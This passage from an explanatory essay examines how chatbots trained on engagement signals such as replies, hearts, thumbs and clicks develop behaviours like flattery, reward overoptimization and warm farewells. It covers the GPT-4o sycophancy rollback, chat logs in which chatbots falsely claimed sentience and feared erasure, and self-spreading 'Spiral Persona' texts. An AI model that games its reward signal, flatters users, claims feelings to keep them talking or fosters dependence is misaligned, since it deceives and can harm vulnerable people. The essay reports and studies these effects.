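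Neither paper examines which emotions the selected replies expressed. The only outside evidence is the audit of farewells, in which Chai, the app with the best-documented engagement optimization, had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them.

### Meta's characters

Meta started with a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and still improved it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the company's model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested eight new versions against their predecessors for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users interacted with them.

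One version raised the amount of use by 18.2% and a later one raised it by 11.2%, which would compound to 31% if both gains lasted. A week is too short to tell whether they did. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, most of a warm chatbot's initial advantage disappeared within a month. Part of one version's gain also came from letting the characters send pictures without being asked, which has little to do with conversation.

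The eighth test showed overoptimization with live users. The team had optimized version 12 so strongly that one reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. But the amount of use fell by 2.9%, and the replies had filled up with emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat any rate above 65% as a warning, and later versions improved engagement again.

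The team's reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to November 2024 picked the reply that people preferred in only 54.6% of live chats from the next batch, barely better than guessing. Retraining with the new batch raised this to 66.9%. Training the chatbot on recent conversations instead of older ones also increased usage by 10.6%.

Meta relied mainly on trained annotators to guide its chatbot's training, asking them to choose the more engaging of two replies. The team also tried predicting users' thumbs-ups, but found that people often gave them at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking or flattering them. A model trained directly to earn thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. The team therefore used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help choose training examples.

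Among the published measures of the characters' style, positive tone rose from about 45% of replies to 60%, and preachiness fell. The measures don't include how often characters claimed to have feelings or objected to a user leaving, so either could have changed unnoticed.

### Training for hearts

A second Meta team did train on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to a reply from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. They then trained the assistant using this reward model alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them.

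In absolute terms, hearts rose from 0.100% to 0.128% of replies, an increase of 28 per 100,000. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the conversations most like those on a companion app. The assistant became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The assistant also learned to say goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation and the reward model therefore gave farewells high scores. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the user says hello and a high-scoring reply tells them it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

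Training for hearts taught the assistant to end conversations warmly, which is almost the reverse of a needy farewell, although both involve affection. A company that rewards further messages would be more likely to get a chatbot that drags conversations out. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active in their second week, but the assistant still learned a habit that probably reduces use.

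### Advertisements written for clicks

The clearest test of training on clicks comes from advertising. Meta offers advertisers a tool that writes several versions of their text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which wording got more clicks. Meta then used reinforcement learning to train AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write text that scored well.

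For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers received either AdLlama or a model that Meta had trained to imitate good advertisements. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations of their ads with AdLlama, which suggests that they liked its drafts better.

| Product | Signal | Largest reported gain | Compared with |
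|---|---|---|---|
| Chai (Irvine and colleagues) | Whether the user kept talking | 51% longer conversations | Same chatbot, one unselected draft |
| Meta's characters (Nie and colleagues) | Mainly annotators' choices | 19.4% more use in a week | A previous, already tuned version |
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Hearts | 28% more hearts | Same training without the heart reward |
| AdLlama (Jiang and colleagues) | Clicks | 6.7% higher click rate | A model that imitated good ads |

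AdLlama's gain was much smaller than Chai's, partly because its baseline was better. The model it was compared with had been trained on carefully chosen ads, and Facebook's delivery system already favored whichever variation did best. AdLlama also had less control, since advertisers could edit or ignore its suggestions and it could not change the picture, the product or the audience. Meta trained it only once on old data, so it couldn't learn from clicks on its own ads.

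The outcomes also differ in a way that exaggerates the contrast. A conversation gives the system a new chance with every reply, and small improvements add up. Suppose a user answers each reply with probability q. The average conversation then has

1 / (1 − q)

replies from the chatbot. If q is 95%, that is 20 replies. Raising q to 96.7% makes it 30, so a conversation can become 50% longer when each reply is less than 2% more likely to get an answer. Measured per message, AdLlama's improvement may have been larger than Chai's.

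A single farewell plea is more like an advertisement than a conversation because it has one chance to change one decision. With a 6.7% improvement, a plea that keeps 20 of every 100 departing users would keep about 21. Chai's arithmetic would be a better guide to the effect over a year of nightly conversations.

### The GPT-4o update

Users' approval can select for emotional appeals, as OpenAI found by accident in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

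The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable replies.

OpenAI released the update after automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it gave more weight to the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

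Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI tested a handful of candidate updates on users before deciding which to release. Users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH, which also made them more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

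In this test, the flattery increased daily return, or at least didn't reduce it, even though daily return is a long-term measure and people might be expected to tire of empty flattery. The complaints came within days of release from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical of the people in the test.

The process selected flattery, and neither account describes GPT-4o pleading with users or claiming to be afraid. A thumbs-up button may even discourage such displays, because people who feel guilty have less reason to press it than people who feel admired. Still, the case shows that a display no one at the company wanted can reach hundreds of millions of people, even when the staff responsible for judging tone have noticed it.

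Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version restored in the rollback, was also sycophantic by CEO Sam Altman's description, but that OpenAI kept it for its gains in math, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. It is unclear from these cases how many crises ChatGPT caused, because many of its 800 million weekly users would be in crisis anyway.

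OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to test for sycophancy. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. In conversations sampled after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found signs of possible psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, which would be about 1.2 million people.

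Some users resisted the change because they found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and later let users choose a friendlier personality. In October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some of those users campaigned to save it.

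That campaign may be the largest case so far of people acting to keep an AI running. Some of them simply preferred GPT-4o for writing or work. But to the extent that they acted out of affection, OpenAI had produced this response by training a model to please people, without any display of distress. Getting people to try to keep a model running is one of the strongest effects such a display could have.

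### Chat logs from people who were harmed

Some of the people who became most involved with GPT-4o encountered claims of sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labeled every message for 28 themes, such as romantic interest, and its labels matched the researchers' labels 78% of the time in a sample.

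The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, for example by claiming emotions or consciousness. All but one participant received such messages. A recurring theme was the fear that a unique, conscious chatbot would be erased. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against AIs and talked of killing its employees.

Moore and colleagues also measured how many messages remained in a conversation after each theme appeared, comparing messages at similar points in their conversations. Conversations continued for over 50% more messages after the chatbot claimed to be sentient, and for more than twice as many after either side expressed romantic interest.

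Claims of sentience may keep people talking, but the conversations could also be long for other reasons. If someone has a 500-message conversation for an unrelated reason and it turns to consciousness, every early claim of sentience will have hundreds of messages after it. Users also often raised the subject themselves. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience within the next three messages. A third factor could explain both the claims and the length. For example, a romantic role-play may be long because the user enjoys it and full of declared feelings because the user asked for them. The researchers acknowledge that these topics could either promote long conversations or result from them.

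The sample also limits the findings, because many participants came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, and the study excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The 21.2% therefore describes conversations that went badly wrong and is a poor estimate of how often chatbots claim sentience in general. Without logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm, we can't tell whether such claims were more common among users who were harmed. A developer could test whether claims of sentience cause users to send more messages by running an ordinary A/B test that removes the claims for some users.

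### Personas that users spread

People can also select emotional displays without a company's involvement. One of Moore's participants asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into many new conversations, revising it along the way. The chatbot responded that the participant had built a scaffolding for symbolic consciousness.

If people share such messages, the ones that move readers to copy them will spread and the rest will disappear. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) searched hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found many people posting text from AI characters that claimed to be sentient. The characters had oddly similar interests, especially spirals, so Lopez calls them Spiral Personas. Some encouraged their users to "awaken" more such characters. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, describes the copied texts as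 seeds and spores.

No company designed this process. Engagement optimization on a companion app keeps replies that make people stay, whereas a text here survives only if someone makes the effort to pass it on, often believing they are helping a conscious being. Displays of fear or longing might do better under that kind of selection than in Chai's tests.

Copying may not explain why the characters are alike, because a single model talking to thousands of people in similar moods could produce the same themes each time. Selection would predict that later versions of these texts persuade people better than early ones, but nobody seems to have tested this. The comparison with parasites is also disputed. Lopez thinks that psychosis is the exception and that many cases are fairly benign, and a reader's comment on the post argues that the users may be altruists who are mistaken about who needs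 their help. A search of public accounts finds the people who post most and can't show how rare they are.

The process also depends on the model adopting the role, so a text that worked last month may stop working when a company replaces its model or trains the next one to avoid such roles.

### Laws and company policies

As of December 2026, no major jurisdiction bans training a chatbot on engagement as such. Several restrict what can come out of it.

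Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break this rule without meaning to, because the ban covers a system's effect as well as its purpose. The European Commission's guidelines mention systems that learn to manipulate people as a way of gaming human feedback in training. The threshold of significant harm makes the ban difficult to apply. A plea that keeps someone chatting for another 26 seconds almost certainly falls below the threshold. A year of pleas that cut someone off from their friends might meet it, but a regulator would have to prove that it did.

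California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and suggest a break. People harmed by violations can sue. An early draft also required operators to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use the product more. Legislators removed that requirement, so a chatbot that discloses it is an AI can still plead with adult users to stay.

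China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, are the most direct. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from making emotional dependence or the replacement of human relationships a design goal. It also required companion services to stop when a user asks to leave and not obstruct them. That would cover every manipulative farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, including the polite curiosity hook. The ban on designing for dependence is harder to apply to a company that aimed only for longer conversations and made users dependent as a side effect.

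Developers' policies go further in some respects, but developers can change them. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, and in its published guidelines it tells its models to support users' ties with other people and to treat their own consciousness as an open question. Joanne Jang, who then led the team responsible for ChatGPT's behavior, wrote in 2025 that giving the assistant a fear of death or a drive to preserve itself would invite unhealthy dependence. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude also reject engagement that doesn't serve the user. But they allow Claude to express any emotions it may have in suitable settings, because the company doesn't want to train a model to hide its internal states. A rule against all displays of distress would conflict with that aim.

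These choices seem to affect how much chatbots encourage attachment. In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who grew steadily more attached to eight chatbots from four companies. Whatever their size, chatbots from the same company behaved much more alike than chatbots from different companies. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that training after the initial stage matters most. Anthropic's two models encouraged attachment least, OpenAI's more, and xAI's and Google's most. One of Google's models told a simulated user, a lonely widower, that he was never "gone" from its perspective.

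The size of the gap is uncertain. The highest-scoring chatbot encouraged attachment 7.1 times as much as the lowest according to one AI judge, but only 2.4 times as much according to another. The first judge and the model that played the users were both Anthropic models, but the second judge, from OpenAI, ranked the eight chatbots in almost the same order.
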